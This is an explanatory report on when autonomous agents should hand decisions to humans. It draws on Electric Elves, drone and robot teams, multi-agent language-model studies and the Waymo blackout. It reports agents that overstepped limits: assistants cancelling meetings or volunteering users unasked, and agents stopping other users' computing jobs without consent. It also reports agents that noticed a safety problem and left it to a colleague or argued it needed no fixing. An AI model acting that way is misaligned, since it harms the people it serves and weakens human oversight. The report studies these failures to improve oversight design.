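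Regulators may also struggle to learn how often vehicles stop in bad places. SAE, an engineering standards body, pointed out in April 2026 that the new UN rules do not require a report when a vehicle completes its fallback but stops somewhere unsafe. The rules also do not define an unsafe stopping place, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). A company could therefore record a car that stopped across a fire station's exit as a successful fallback.

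Some machines cannot stop. An airliner has to keep flying, and a spacecraft braking into orbit has only one chance. Their fallback has to be a way of continuing, such as the backup engine in NASA's Saturn simulation. Software can have the same problem. If an agent pauses halfway through moving customer records between two databases, both may be unusable until somebody replies. It should finish or undo the current batch before it waits.

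The agent can avoid many of these situations by asking for help earlier, while it still has somewhere safe to wait. For example, a self-driving car that is unsure whether it can cross a junction should ask at the stop line, where it can reasonably stay if nobody answers.

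## What happened when such plans ran in an office

The most complete record of transfer-of-control strategies in real use comes from Electric Elves, a team of software assistants that ran at the University of Southern California's Information Sciences Institute from June to December 2000. Each assistant worked for one member of a research group and tracked that person's calendar, computer activity and location. If its user seemed likely to miss the start of a meeting, the assistant could ask the user what to do, postpone the meeting, or tell the others whether to expect the user. The assistants also helped choose presenters for research meetings and ordered lunch. They reached their users through dialogue boxes on office computers, mobile phones and Palm handheld computers.

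The stakes were low. At worst, an assistant could cancel the wrong meeting, keep people waiting or volunteer someone for a talk they didn't want to give, and an apology was usually enough to fix the mistake. The researchers hoped for more serious uses. *Electric Elves* (Chalupsky, Gil and colleagues, 2002) suggests that similar agents could organise people and equipment after an earthquake, and USC Viterbi's *The Hardest Working Elves in Cyberspace* looks ahead to military manoeuvres involving thousands of troops.

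The trial can't show that the method is safe enough for such work. A group can nearly always move a meeting, and the model treated every user's answer as correct, which the school-bus incident shows is dangerous. But the assistants had to decide how long to wait for a silent human while other people bore the losses from the delay, a problem that also arises in critical situations. Their failures are therefore more useful to a designer of critical systems than their success rate.

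### Learned rules and a five-minute limit

The first assistants used decision trees, which are branching sets of rules that a program learns from past cases. Each assistant used one tree to choose what to do about a meeting and another to choose whether to ask the user first. To collect examples, the assistant suggested an action and had the user tick a box to show whether it should ask in similar situations.

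*Don't Cancel My Barcelona Trip* (Scerri, Tambe and colleagues, 2000) describes a two-week pilot with five people and gives results for two of them. One user's assistant stopped making errors after ten meetings, and that user let it make every decision. The other user's assistant kept making errors, and that user let it make no decisions. The assistants' decision trees used 11 or 12 facts about each case, but these two users had supplied only 20 and 10 cases, which could hardly cover rare but important meetings.

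When a decision tree called for asking a person, the assistant waited indefinitely for an answer, even if colleagues were already sitting in the meeting room. Scerri and colleagues added a five-minute limit, after which the assistant acted on its learned rule. This helped, but once the assistants were running all day, the researchers recorded four serious failures, each of which can be traced to something the trees left out.

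One assistant wrongly cancelled a meeting that its user, the researcher Milind Tambe, had with the director of his division, because it had generalised too broadly from its training examples. Its decision tree predicted what he would probably want but didn't account for how much harm a mistake would do. Decision quality depends on both. A cancellation that is 90% likely to be right may still have low decision quality if a mistake would offend the director.

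Another assistant cancelled the group's weekly research meeting because a time limit forced it to decide before its user replied. Assistants could postpone meetings, but this one had no way to use a postponement to give its user more time to reply. A short delay would have been much less disruptive than a mistaken cancellation.

Tambe's assistant also volunteered him for a presentation that he did not want to give. Its learned rule was again too broad, and the five-minute limit was set without considering how likely a user was to reply in that time. Users took about two days on average to decide whether to present. If response times follow an exponential distribution, as the researchers assumed, the chance of a reply within five minutes was about 0.2%, so the assistant was in effect deciding alone. With the same limit, the chance of a reply was 63% for a user at a desk, who took five minutes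 on average, and 8% for a user with a Palm, who took an hour.

In the remaining case, an assistant postponed one meeting almost 50 times, five minutes at a time, for a total of about four hours. It applied its rule correctly every time, but the rule ignored the growing disruption from repeated rescheduling. The assistant also looked only one step ahead, so it never compared many short delays with one long one.

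Scerri and colleagues accept that the trees might eventually have learned to avoid these problems, but only with a very large amount of training data. Their model also explains why the five-minute limit sometimes worked. The limit works well when the user's decision is worth about as much as the assistant's, and very badly when the user's is worth ten times as much.

### Planning with a Markov decision process

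The researchers replaced the trees for these decisions with Markov decision processes, which have four parts: states, actions, transitions and rewards.

A state described a meeting's situation at one moment, including the original and current start times, the time remaining, the user's location and any reply from the user. Each meeting had 2,800 possible states, mainly because the researchers divided time very finely. In each state, the assistant could ask the user, wait, postpone the meeting by one of several amounts, cancel it, or announce that the user would or would not attend.

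Transitions are the probabilities of moving from one state to another. For example, after the assistant asked a question, the user might reply, stay silent, or walk from the office to the meeting room. A postponement set the clock back.

The assistant received a reward if the meeting took place and a larger one if its user attended. It was penalized if colleagues had to wait, if it changed the meeting time, or if it interrupted the user. The penalty for interrupting was higher for a phone message than for a dialogue box. The penalty for postponing depended on the number of people attending, the length of the delay and how often the meeting had already moved. A fourth postponement carried an infinite penalty, so no assistant could repeat the 50 delays.

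Chalupsky and colleagues give an example of a plan this method produced. If the user has not arrived five minutes before the meeting, the assistant asks what to do. At the start time, it waits. If the user is still absent five minutes later, it postpones the meeting by 15 minutes.

The program might arrive at such a plan as in this example, which uses invented numbers. Suppose postponing the meeting is worth 6, whether at the start time or five minutes later. An answer from the user is worth 10, and making colleagues wait five minutes subtracts 2. A user at a desk has a 63% chance of answering in that time, so waiting is worth 0.63 × 10 + 0.37 × 6 − 2 = 6.5, slightly more than the 6 from postponing at once. For a user with a Palm, the chance is 8%, so waiting is worth only 4.3 and the assistant should postpone immediately.

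The value of waiting depends on the value of the states that may follow, so the program repeats this calculation for every state until the values settle. If the user leaves the desk, the state changes, and the best action may change too.

### Rules set by users

Users sometimes knew more about their own habits than the designers did, so Scerri and colleagues let them forbid or require particular actions and states. Some users forbade their assistants to move meetings to lunchtime. Others forbade, in certain states, every action except asking the user, which forced the assistant to hand over the decision. This suited people who knew they would always answer if they were in their office when a meeting was due to start.

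The program has to apply these rules several steps ahead. Suppose a user forbids the assistant to cancel a meeting or move it to noon. If those were the only options left for a meeting at 11.45, the assistant would have no permitted action. The program therefore also forbids that state and any earlier action with a chance, however small, of leading to it, such as moving the meeting from 11.30 to 11.45.

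An action satisfies a requirement only if every state it might lead to also satisfies it. If the assistant could loop indefinitely, the requirement counts as unmet, even if the assistant would almost certainly fulfil it eventually. This strictness would be useful in a critical system, where a guarantee to call a human is of little use without a time limit.

The program puts prohibitions first, then requirements, and considers expected value only after both. It can also warn the user when rules conflict. The researchers proved that an assistant starting from a permitted state will never break a prohibition. But the proof assumes that the model includes everything that could happen and that the assistant knows which state it is in. If a location sensor puts the user in the wrong building, the assistant may still do something the user meant to forbid.

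Scerri and colleagues combined all their users' rules, ten in total, and applied them to a version of the meeting model with 2,760 states. The rules eliminated 1,180 states and reduced the average number of permitted actions in the rest from 3.3 to 2.5. They also made planning 28% faster. That still left the assistant with many choices, and no single user was able or willing to write ten rules.

### Seven months of use

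Ten people used the assistants, which monitored nearly 700 meetings according to Scerri and colleagues. For most users, about half the meetings were moved or did not take place, and the assistants usually made at least half of these changes by themselves. Chalupsky and colleagues instead report 1,128 monitored meetings over the same seven months, of which assistants rescheduled 230 and people 55. Neither group explains the difference, so the assistants' exact share of the changes is uncertain, but people clearly still had to step in regularly.

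After the new method replaced the trees, the assistants never repeated any of the four serious errors. Their remaining mistakes were usually minor, such as asking a user a few minutes too early. This is good evidence that the researchers had fixed the known faults, but not that the error rate was very low. Even if the new version had handled all 700 meetings without a serious error, the true rate could still be as high as one in 230, at 95% confidence. At that rate, a robotaxi fleet making 10,000 requests a day could have more than 40 serious errors daily. The researchers also tested the system on their own group, without a comparison group.

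Some users adapted to the assistants too, and began arriving a minute or two early in case their assistant classed them as late and postponed the meeting. Others were uncomfortable that a web page showed where they were, or worried about the security of the credit card numbers used to order lunch.

Tambe, Bowring and colleagues (2008), in a retrospective also called *Electric Elves*, include problems with privacy and office social norms among the project's main lessons. They had set out to study coordination between software agents and had not expected these problems. The AI Incident Database now lists the trial as an incident because of them, under the title *Machine Personal Assistants Failed to Maintain Social Norms*. The planning method could take into account only the harms that its designers had included in the rewards.

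### How the best strategy varied

Scerri and colleagues calculated the value of different strategies for a small meeting in which the user participated actively and a large one in which the user mostly listened. In the table, which omits the strategies' time limits, A is the assistant, H is the user and D is a postponement.

| Meeting and user's location | A | HA | HDA | What the assistant did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
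| Small, in the office | 14.8 | 41.9 | 42.05 | DDHDA |
| Small, away from the department | 14.8 | 31.4 | 28.0 | DDHA |
| Small, at the meeting place | 14.8 | 39.2 | 39.1 | HA |
| Large, in the office | 14.6 | 30.74 | 30.65 | DDHA |
| Large, away from the department | 14.6 | 14.6 | 7.7 | DDHA |
| Large, at the meeting place | 14.5 | 25.1 | 23.5 | HA |

For a small meeting with the user in the office, asking the user before deciding had nearly three times the value of the agent deciding alone. For a large meeting with the user away from the department, asking added no value. Asking and then waiting indefinitely had a negative value in all six cases, ranging from −277 to about −2 × 10¹⁷. The largest losses result from the assumption that the penalty for waiting grows exponentially, so they are not realistic estimates of the harm from a late meeting.

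Apart from the initial postponements, the assistants followed the best or joint-best strategy in every row. These gave them time to reduce their uncertainty, which the simpler calculation left out. The match shows that the program implemented the model correctly, but not that the researchers chose realistic values, because the program and the calculation relied on similar assumptions.

Choosing presenters needed much less planning. The assistants submitted bids saying whether their users were able and willing to present, and either the human team leader or the agent running the auction picked a winner. Waiting could bring better bids but left the presenter less time to prepare. Of the seven auctions that Scerri and colleagues list, the agent decided five. In one of those, it had only four bids from nine users. People decided the other two because of special circumstances such as a visitor.

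The losses from delay were the same each time, and bids arrived in a fairly consistent pattern, so one strategy, HA, was always best. The researchers found that three lines of code could replace the whole decision process. In a comparison on records of three auctions, the decision process closed them with 25%, 14% and 29% of the time remaining, and the three-line version with 26%, 20% and 23%. Three auctions make a small test, but the result suggests that a designer should check how much conditions vary before building a complicated planner.

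The experiment with random teams was meant to show that the office was not a special case. The researchers randomly chose each team's response times, decision qualities and rate of loss, and the penalty for a postponement and its length. Of the best strategies, 70% transferred control more than once. However, losses grew exponentially in every team, which favours asking a better decision-maker first and then taking the decision back. The 70% figure could be lower where losses build up steadily.

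### Why a middling price leads to more requests

Scerri and colleagues found that as postponing a task became more harmful, the agent asked for help more often at first and then less often. It acted least autonomously when the harm was moderate.

For example, suppose an assistant thinks there is a 50% chance that its user will be late for a meeting. If the user is late and the assistant has not postponed the meeting, colleagues lose 20. Asking the user causes a loss of 3 but always gets the right answer in time, so the assistant postpones only if it needs to.

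| Price of postponing | Expected loss if it postpones without asking | Expected loss if it leaves the meeting alone | Expected loss if it asks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 10 | 4 |
| 10 | 10 | 10 | 8 |
| 18 | 18 | 10 | 12 |

The assistant can postpone a meeting just in case when the penalty for postponing is low, but does better to leave the meeting alone when the penalty is very high. Asking is best only when the penalty is between 6 and 14, because a wrong decision either way then does enough harm to justify the interruption.

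In the experiment, the researchers varied the penalty for postponing and counted the states in which the assistant would ask the user under the resulting plan. The count rose and then fell as the penalty increased. The same happened as they increased the loss from keeping colleagues waiting, where requests fell at the high end because the assistant could not risk a slow reply. Small changes around the values used in the office had little effect on the plans, but small changes in other ranges had much more. The researchers counted rare and common states equally, so the results do not show how many requests a user would receive in a day.

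The number of requests is therefore a poor measure of caution. If a robotaxi gets a safer place to stop, it may ask for help less often because stopping without an answer now does little harm. But if stopping was previously so dangerous that the car always kept going, a safer place to stop may make it ask more often.

The assistants also planned each decision in isolation, which Scerri and colleagues recognised as a limitation. If two people were running late for the same meeting, both assistants might interrupt their users, even though postponing the meeting once could have given both enough time. To avoid this, each assistant would have to consider what the other was likely to do.

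## Finding the team decisions that need a human

The office assistants planned separately, so they could miss a single postponement that would have suited two late users. Choosing that postponement is a coordination decision, which is one about how a team works together, such as who does which task or whether to drop a plan. An agent's doubt about its own next move can trigger a handover, but a team can get into trouble even when every member is confident. Someone therefore has to identify the coordination decision before it can be handed to a human.

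### What changes in a team

Suppose 20 drones are fighting several forest fires, and three of them need to know whether to abandon one of the fires. The other 17 can carry on during the wait, so the delay mainly affects those three. It is therefore worth asking early, while there is still other work to do. *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, a 2026 analysis of several agents sharing one human, found that having more independent work can encourage an agent to ask sooner. But the fires keep moving during the wait, and by the time a commander answers "send drone 7", drone 7 may have run out of water.

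No single drone has information about the whole situation. Suppose ten drones each have a 98% chance of doing their own part correctly, and the plan fails if any one of them fails. If each drone alerts a human only when its own chance of success is below 95%, none of them will send an alert. But if their failures are independent, the plan has only about an 82% chance of success.

Several humans may be able to answer, so the operator's reliability, q, is no longer a single number. Suppose one commander is right 95% of the time and takes 60 seconds, and another is right 90% of the time and takes 10 seconds. If a mistake counts as a loss of 400 units, choosing the slower commander lowers the expected loss from mistakes by 20 units. Waiting the extra 50 seconds is worthwhile only if the delay adds less than 0.4 units of loss per second.

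Coordination decisions also affect one another. If two fires each need another drone and only one is free, separate requests could lead two commanders to send the same drone to different places. The team should ask about both fires in one request.

Once the team has found a decision, transfer-of-control strategies and most of the earlier criteria still apply, but the calculation must also include the chance that the team finds the decision at all. Suppose an undetected problem counts as a loss of 400, a request as a loss of 100, and a commander who hears of a problem fixes it 95% of the time. Detecting a problem is then worth 280 (0.95 × 400 − 100). If the team detects only a quarter of its problems, the average value per problem falls to 70, and even a perfect commander would raise it only to 75.

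False alarms, by contrast, are a reason to alert the commander less often. With the same figures, sending an alarm to the commander is worthwhile only if more than about 26% of such alarms are real, assuming the commander does no harm when the alarm is false.

### Coordination as a set of jobs

Scerri, Sycara and Tambe (2004), in *Adjustable Autonomy in the Context of Coordination*, designed a way to find the team decisions that need a human in a large group of unmanned aircraft with a few human commanders. Coordination software often assigns tasks and starts and stops plans in a single block, which leaves no obvious place for a human to step in. The researchers split this block into explicit roles, so that finding an aircraft for a task became a separate role, like flying to the target. Software normally fills that role, but a human can take it over without taking control of any aircraft.

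Making these jobs explicit also lets the software track each one's progress. It checks for three warning signs: a task that nobody has taken, a team member with nothing to do, and a plan that has run too long. Each sign is local, meaning that one member can detect it without information about what the rest of the team is doing. For instance, an aircraft can detect that it is idle even if it cannot determine why.

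Each sign triggers a decision with a set of options and a default action. The next table shows how this might work for the firefighting drones.

| Warning sign | Possible cause | Options | Default action |
|---|---|---|---|
| No drone has taken a task | Every capable drone is busy | Keep looking, accept a less suitable drone, or drop the plan | Keep looking until a deadline, then drop the plan |
| A drone has nothing to do | There are more drones than tasks, or nobody has reported a new fire | Hold it in reserve, move it, or start a new plan | Hold it in reserve |
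| A plan has run far longer than usual | The wind is strong, or a leaking gas main keeps relighting the fire | Continue, send more drones, or cancel | Continue |

A small software agent then takes charge of the decision. It moves from one team member to another, carrying a transfer-of-control strategy. It tries to reach a human suited to the decision, and if that fails, it makes the decision itself. No central computer has to collect the state of the whole team, which helps when the team is large or its radio links are poor.

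All three signs measure activity, so they don't show when a busy team is doing the wrong thing. The drones could fill every task, stay fully occupied and finish on time while spraying the wrong valley. Somebody has to compare the result with the plan's purpose to catch that mistake.

### Eighty aircraft and two commanders

Scerri, Sycara and Tambe tested the design in a simulation with 80 unmanned aircraft and two simulated commanders, who took between 5 and 120 seconds to answer. They ran six scenarios ten times each. Each run produced about 100 coordination decisions. About 20% of these reached a commander, and the software agents settled the rest.

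If the answer times were spread evenly over that range, 20 decisions would have taken the commanders about 20 minutes combined, and all 100 would have taken more than an hour and a half. The experiment therefore shows that the software can find coordination decisions in a large team and pass a manageable share of them to the commanders.

The study does not show that the right 20% reached the commanders. Both commanders were programs, and the study did not measure whether their answers helped the team more than the defaults would have. It also gave the commanders no context. A human commander who saw only "Plan 14 is overdue: continue, reinforce or cancel?" could do little more than guess, and would need an explanation of the situation, which the captain of Air France 447 never got.

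The approach is also paradoxical, because software that can reliably identify a problem can often solve it too. A rule precise enough to detect that a task is unfilled because every drone with a heat camera is busy could also assign one of those drones to the task next. As designers add such rules, fewer decisions should need a human.

This leaves at least two kinds of problem for people. In the first, the software can detect a symptom but not its cause. A drone can measure that its fire has burned for twice the usual time, but its software may have no representation of gas mains, one of which could be feeding the fire. In the second, the software can identify the problem, but a person should make the choice. If there are too few drones to save both a village and a power station, further diagnosis won't settle which to protect. Warning signs should therefore be judged by how often they reveal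 these two kinds of problem. If a sign mostly reveals problems with an obvious answer, that is a reason to automate the answer.

### Predicting who will do better

A team of robots at Carnegie Mellon University used a more exact rule for deciding when to ask. *Coordinated Multiagent Teams and Sliding Autonomy for Large-Scale Assembly* (Sellner, Heger and colleagues, 2006) describes how three robots built a square frame from four beams and four connectors, as a rough trial for building structures in space. One robot carried the cameras, a crane held each connector still, and a third robot pushed the beams in. "Sliding autonomy" is the paper's term for adjustable autonomy.

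They divided most tasks into an action part and a monitoring part, and a human could take either. When a beam slides into a connector, the final gap is about the size of the robots' measurement error. The robot can do the pushing, but a human watching the video is often better at judging when the beam is in. The roles reverse when the camera robot loses sight of a marker, because a human is better at deciding where to look and the software is better at recognising the marker.

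The robots decided whether to ask by comparing two expected times, one if the robot made the next attempt and one if the human did. For the robot, this is

P × (time if it succeeds) + (1 − P) × (time lost if it fails + expected time from then on),

where P is its chance of success given how often it has already failed. The calculation for the human has the same form. "Expected time from then on" again assumes that whoever is likely to be faster makes the next attempt.

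Suppose a robot succeeds in 80% of first attempts. A success takes 60 seconds, a failure takes 120 seconds, and after one failure its chance of success falls to 40%. The operator always succeeds but needs 150 seconds. If the robot tries first and calls the operator after a failure, the expected time is 0.8 × 60 + 0.2 × (120 + 150) = 102 seconds, less than the operator would need alone. After one failure, the robot should ask for help, because trying again first would take an expected 186 more seconds, compared with 150 for the operator. If practice cuts the operator's time to 80 seconds, the operator should do the task from the start.

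The robots learned these figures from earlier attempts and kept separate records for each operator. For a novice, they used a learning curve to predict how long the next attempt would take, usually for the first 15 to 20 attempts. They counted an attempt as failed if it went on much longer than usual, much like an overdue plan in the aircraft simulation. The agent in *Requesting Expert Reasoning* (2026) uses a simpler version. It counts a subtask as failed if it takes too many steps, and it calls a human after more than three failures. This is easier to build, but the limit on failures is the same whether the available human is an expert or a beginner. Sellner and colleagues rejected fixed rules like this because none covers every exceptional case.

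### What the assembly robots gained

Two members of the project acted as operators in 48 trials each, and the robots did another 24 alone. In each trial, the team assembled one side of the square. The robots succeeded in 75% of the trials they did alone. When the operators controlled everything remotely, 96% of trials succeeded, but a side took 729 to 911 seconds on average, compared with 437 to 492 seconds in every arrangement with some autonomy. The operators also reported about twice the workload under full remote control.

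Sliding autonomy was about as fast as full autonomy and generally more reliable. In one version, only the robots could start a handover, while the operator did something else with the video switched off. In the other, the operator watched throughout and could also step in without being asked. Success generally rose with the operator's involvement, but for one of the two operators, the version in which only the robots could request help did no better than full autonomy. Sellner and colleagues explain that such requests help only with failures the robots can detect. An operator who watches all the time can catch failures the robots miss, but can't watch many teams at once.

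The trials were few, with 18 successes out of 24 (75%) and 23 out of 24 (96%). The operators were also experts. The researchers had hoped to recruit newcomers, but after 14 hours of training the newcomers were still three times slower than the experts.

The robots kept working while a human did one of the jobs. If an operator was steering the crane, the camera robot watched for the connector to be secured, and the third robot then moved in with its beam. But the team lost its coordination if the operator went beyond the expected job or undid an earlier step.

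In a separate experiment on briefing operators, 32 people played a video game between trials and then had to work out why a robot had called for help. They answered fastest with the main camera view and a simple diagram, after a replay of 5 to 10 seconds. They were most accurate after a 20-second replay, and extra camera views also improved accuracy. A designer can therefore choose the replay length based on how quickly losses build up.

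The prediction rule also had faults. An operator who was better at a task could not easily give it back to the robots, because they would repeat the calculation and return it to the operator. The robots ignored how busy the operator was and might ask for help with several tasks at once.

### Asking teammates first, or watching from outside

A team of robots can sometimes resolve uncertainty without a human. *Probabilistically Correct Language-based Multi-Robot Planning using Conformal Prediction* (Wang, He and Kantaros, 2024) extends the conformal method described earlier to groups of robots. The robots choose their actions in turn, each taking the earlier choices into account. If a robot is left with more than one plausible action, the group restarts the round in a different order. It asks a human only after a set number of attempts have failed.

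Because each robot checks its own options, the human can see which one needs help. A single check on the joint plan would show only that some part of it was uncertain, and it would have to compare far more possibilities. Five robots with ten possible actions each have 100,000 combinations. In simulations, the robots needed less human help than centralised versions did, especially in large teams. But each robot detects only uncertainty about its own next action, so if all of them are confident, none will ask for help even when the joint plan is bad.

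The opposite approach is to put one observer outside the team. *Optimizing Delegation in Collaborative Human-AI Hybrid Teams* (Fuchs, Passarella and Conti, 2024) describes a software manager trained for a simulated car shared by a human driver and an automated one. The manager reconsiders who should drive only when the car breaks a limit, for example by getting too close to another vehicle. At best, the pair's performance was 187% of what the better driver achieved alone. This approach suits a car, where one party drives at a time and one observer can see most of what matters, but it would be much harder with 80 aircraft. The warning also comes late, because the car has already broken a limit when the manager responds.

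### Who notices in a team of language models

Developers now divide large jobs among several language-model agents, each with its own instructions and record of the conversation. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026) summarises a study that found 14 distinct types of failure across seven popular multi-agent systems. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out that developers cannot tell from a team's design which of these failures is most likely. The team therefore has to detect problems as it works.

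*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) found that teams are often bad at this. The researchers had agents write a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Either one agent did the whole job, or a manager agent divided it among eight coding agents that used the same model. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the team's program caught 59 percentage points fewer sepsis cases than the single agent's. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but 5 or less for Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.1.

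Another model then read the records of each run to check whether any agent had tested the finished program on real data, noticed that it was missing patients, and tried to fix it. Averaged over the five models, at least one agent in the ordinary team noticed the harm in only 27% of runs. In a second task, where agents built a news recommender that was supposed to avoid misinformation, the figure was 7%. Agents that did notice sometimes left the problem to a colleague or argued that it didn't need fixing.

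The researchers call this diffusion of responsibility. Differences in testing, noticing and fixing statistically accounted for 84% of the sepsis gap but only 16% of the gap in the recommender task, so something else must explain most of the gap there. The researchers observed these behaviours without controlling them, so even the 84% is suggestive rather than proof of cause.

Having the agents review one another's work, giving them a group chat, and telling every agent that it was responsible for safety each failed to close the gap reliably. Requiring coding agents to report any safety concern to the manager also failed on the sepsis task, since a duty to report problems doesn't help if no one has looked for them.

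The best remedy combined a safety lead with a document written by the manager stating what a safe system had to do. The lead was one of the coding agents, assigned to check the complete program and authorized to change any part of it. The combination raised the share of sepsis cases caught by an average of 32 points over the ordinary team, compared with 26 for the lead alone. In the recommender task, the combination added about 8 points and the lead alone less than 2.

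A lead can make a team notice more, but the sepsis task also involved a decision that arguably belonged to a human. The agents were told to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 a patient. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500. Of the 400 patients in the training data, 96 had sepsis, so even a perfect program would have had to treat 92 of them, at an average cost of $1,305 across all 400 patients. An agent could have worked this out before anyone wrote any code and asked the hospital which goal to relax. Srinivasan and colleagues studied how the agents settled the conflict by themselves and did not test a handover. Goals that cannot all be met would be a useful fourth warning sign.

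### When each agent serves a different person

The problem is harder when the agents have different users. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) gave each researcher in groups of 4 to 16 an agent, and each group a shared overnight computing budget too small for all its jobs. Agents running Anthropic's Opus 5 achieved 30% of the best possible plan's value, even though they could message one another. A single agent serving everyone achieved 64%.

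Larger teams also had more agents that did nothing. As teams grew from four to sixteen agents, the share that ever acted fell from 66% to 10% with Sonnet 5, and from 82% to 25% with GPT-5.6-sol. Software could easily have detected this with the 2004 test for idle members. Some active GPT and Qwen agents overstepped by stopping or shrinking other users' jobs without consent, about four to seven times per run. Teams usually scored higher when this happened, but a warning that an agent is about to cancel another user's work should still go to a human.

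Adding a lead agent helped here too. When the researchers told the lead to rank jobs by value, teams of four and eight agents did better than the single agent, but the largest teams did not.

In another test, agents booked urgent patients into a full clinic, and the facts about a patient's urgency sometimes arrived in several separate calls. When Opus 5 agents failed to properly book a patient whose facts arrived this way, at least one agent had every relevant fact by the end 80% of the time, and the agent handling the patient had them all 57% of the time. In many of these cases, asking a human for more information would not have helped, because the agents needed the designer to tell them what to do with the information they had. Clearer instructions, including a rule not to offer urgent patients an alternative to a same-day visit, raised success across all the clinic scenarios from 70.5%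 to 95.3%.

### Who may call a human

Designers disagree about which agents should be able to reach a human. In *SPOQ* (2026), a system for writing software, the human counts as a member of the team, and agents can pause to ask for help with an unclear requirement or a decision beyond their scope. *OrchVis* (2025) argues that the human should oversee the team through a lead agent, because dealing directly with agents takes more effort as their number grows. The lead agent supervises the others and summarises their work for the human.

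Microsoft's *Magentic-UI* (2025) falls between the two. A lead agent keeps a written plan, checks after each round whether the current step is complete or the plan needs changing, and chooses who acts next. It can choose the human, but is instructed to try the other agents first. A separate check requires the human's approval before actions that are hard to undo, such as uploading a file, regardless of the lead agent's judgment.

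A test of this approach used 162 questions that required web searches, files and calculations. The agents answered 30.3% correctly on their own and 51.9% with a simulated user who had extra information about each task, although they asked for help in only 10% of tasks. Those requests don't explain all of the improvement, because the simulated user also commented on plans at the start and supplied the final answer in 18% of tasks when the agents had none. The simulated user was a language model that answered every time, so the result probably overstates how well the agents would do with busy people.

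If only one agent can contact the human, the team avoids duplicate requests but depends on that agent's judgment. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) identified 1,702 recorded conversations in which the team's organisation caused or worsened a failure. In 1,379 of them, a moderator, a supervisor or the step that combined the agents' answers chose badly, left a conflict unresolved or amplified an error. In 348, the supervisor failed to ask the right questions or follow up on unresolved points.

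Letting every agent call the human avoids that bottleneck, but the agents in the sepsis study mostly failed to notice trouble, and some that did notice left it to others. Adding a person to the conversation may not help much either. *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* (2026) found that teams consistently failed to make good use of their own experts, and it recommends explicit roles, with human oversight when the stakes are high.

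The evidence favours a mixed arrangement, although nobody seems to have tested it as a whole. Any agent should be able to raise a warning, and one named agent should test the joint result and decide whether to call a human. The software that runs the team should also raise some warnings itself, since it can detect an unclaimed task, an idle agent or an overdue plan without relying on any model's judgment. This requires a record of what each agent has committed to do. Mirsky and colleagues recommend keeping such a record so that a broken commitment leads the team to reorganise instead of just running the model again. If the named agent doesn't deal with a serious warning in time, the software should send it directly to a human, together with the default action and when it will take effect.

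## Sharing a few operators among many requests

An operator who receives a warning from one team may already be answering requests from others. The escalation threshold derived earlier counts the operator's time and the agent's own wait, but not the wait that a request imposes on other agents. This omission does no harm when the operator is free, but it leads every agent to ask too often when others are queuing.

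Suppose one operator takes 30 seconds per request, and ten cars are waiting behind the car requesting help. Its request delays each of them by 30 seconds, or five minutes in total. If each waiting car blocks a junction and loses 20 units a minute, the delay adds a loss of 100 units to the 100 for the operator's time. If an error means a loss of 400 units and the operator is right 95% of the time, the confidence below which the car should request help falls from 70% to 45%. A car can calculate this only if it has information about the length of the queue.

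Cars in a fleet run the same software in the same city, so one cause can make them all request help at once. If 800 cars each need a minute of help per hour at unrelated moments, about 13 need it at any given time. If a power cut turned off the traffic signals, all 800 could need help in the same minute. Testing one car at one dark signal would not reveal this problem.

### The San Francisco blackout

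On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic signals went dark. Waymo's cars sometimes send a request for confirmation at a dark signal, then wait for the answer.

Waymo (2026) gave a timeline of the power outage in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission. Some traffic signals were dark by noon, but the cars had no notable trouble for the first few hours. At about 3 p.m. the company began calling cars back because its own facilities had lost power. At about 5 p.m. the cars' confirmation requests rose far above normal and answers slowed, so some cars waited at junctions with dark signals and added to the congestion. Waymo suspended the service at about 5.55 p.m.

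City officials gave a different account. Mary Ellen Carroll, who runs the city's Department of Emergency Management, told a hearing in March 2026 that trouble with the robotaxis began almost immediately. According to The Voice of San Francisco, city staff called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times and were once on hold for 53 minutes. Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis* (2026) reports that at 5.46 p.m. the mayor texted Waymo's chief executive that a car was blocking a fire engine on its way to a fire. The chief executive confirmed at 8.24 p.m. that all the locations the mayor had sent were clear.

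A hearing summary from the San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA) lists at least three cars that hindered emergency services. They delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire that had caused the blackout.

News reports gave figures of almost 1,600 stops and about 60 cars moved by hand, and official records support both. In its filing, Waymo counted 1,593 stops of at least two minutes in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. It had 829 cars there, so the average was about two stops per car. (The SFCTA's summary mistakenly refers to more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis.) More than 96% of the stops ended with the car driving on by itself. That leaves at most 63 stops that people had to handle on the spot, and the SFCTA reports at least 63 manual retrievals.

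These figures do not show how many stops the backlog caused. The state's definition covers stops in which a car needs outside help, but Waymo says its count may include cars merely stuck in traffic. It also says some of the cars it retrieved were parked out of the way. The company would not tell the hearing how long disabled cars had obstructed the streets. Its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, so most crossings probably went well, but a single stopped car could still block an ambulance.

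Waymo has since added a staff alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals. It can also mark a whole region as blacked out, which gives the cars more context, so they request fewer confirmations. At the hearing, the company said it had created a system for prioritizing problems and had given its hotline staff more training.

Other fleets have stopped together for different reasons. Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* reports that at least 100 of Baidu's robotaxis stopped in the roads of Wuhan, China, in March 2026 because of what police called a "system failure". On 4 July, dozens of Waymo cars got stuck in heavy traffic after a fireworks display in San Francisco. According to The Machine Record's *Dozens of Waymo robotaxis were stranded in heavy post-fireworks traffic*, some ran out of power and had to be towed. More remote operators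 could not have moved the cars that had run out of power.

### A queue with invented rates

Companies keep their request rates secret, so the rates in this example are invented. Only the 70 remote assistants and 3,000 cars are Waymo's figures, from February 2026.

If each request takes an assistant 30 seconds, 70 assistants can answer 140 requests a minute. On a normal day, 3,000 cars that each ask once an hour send 50 requests a minute. About 25 assistants are busy at any time, and almost every request gets an immediate answer.

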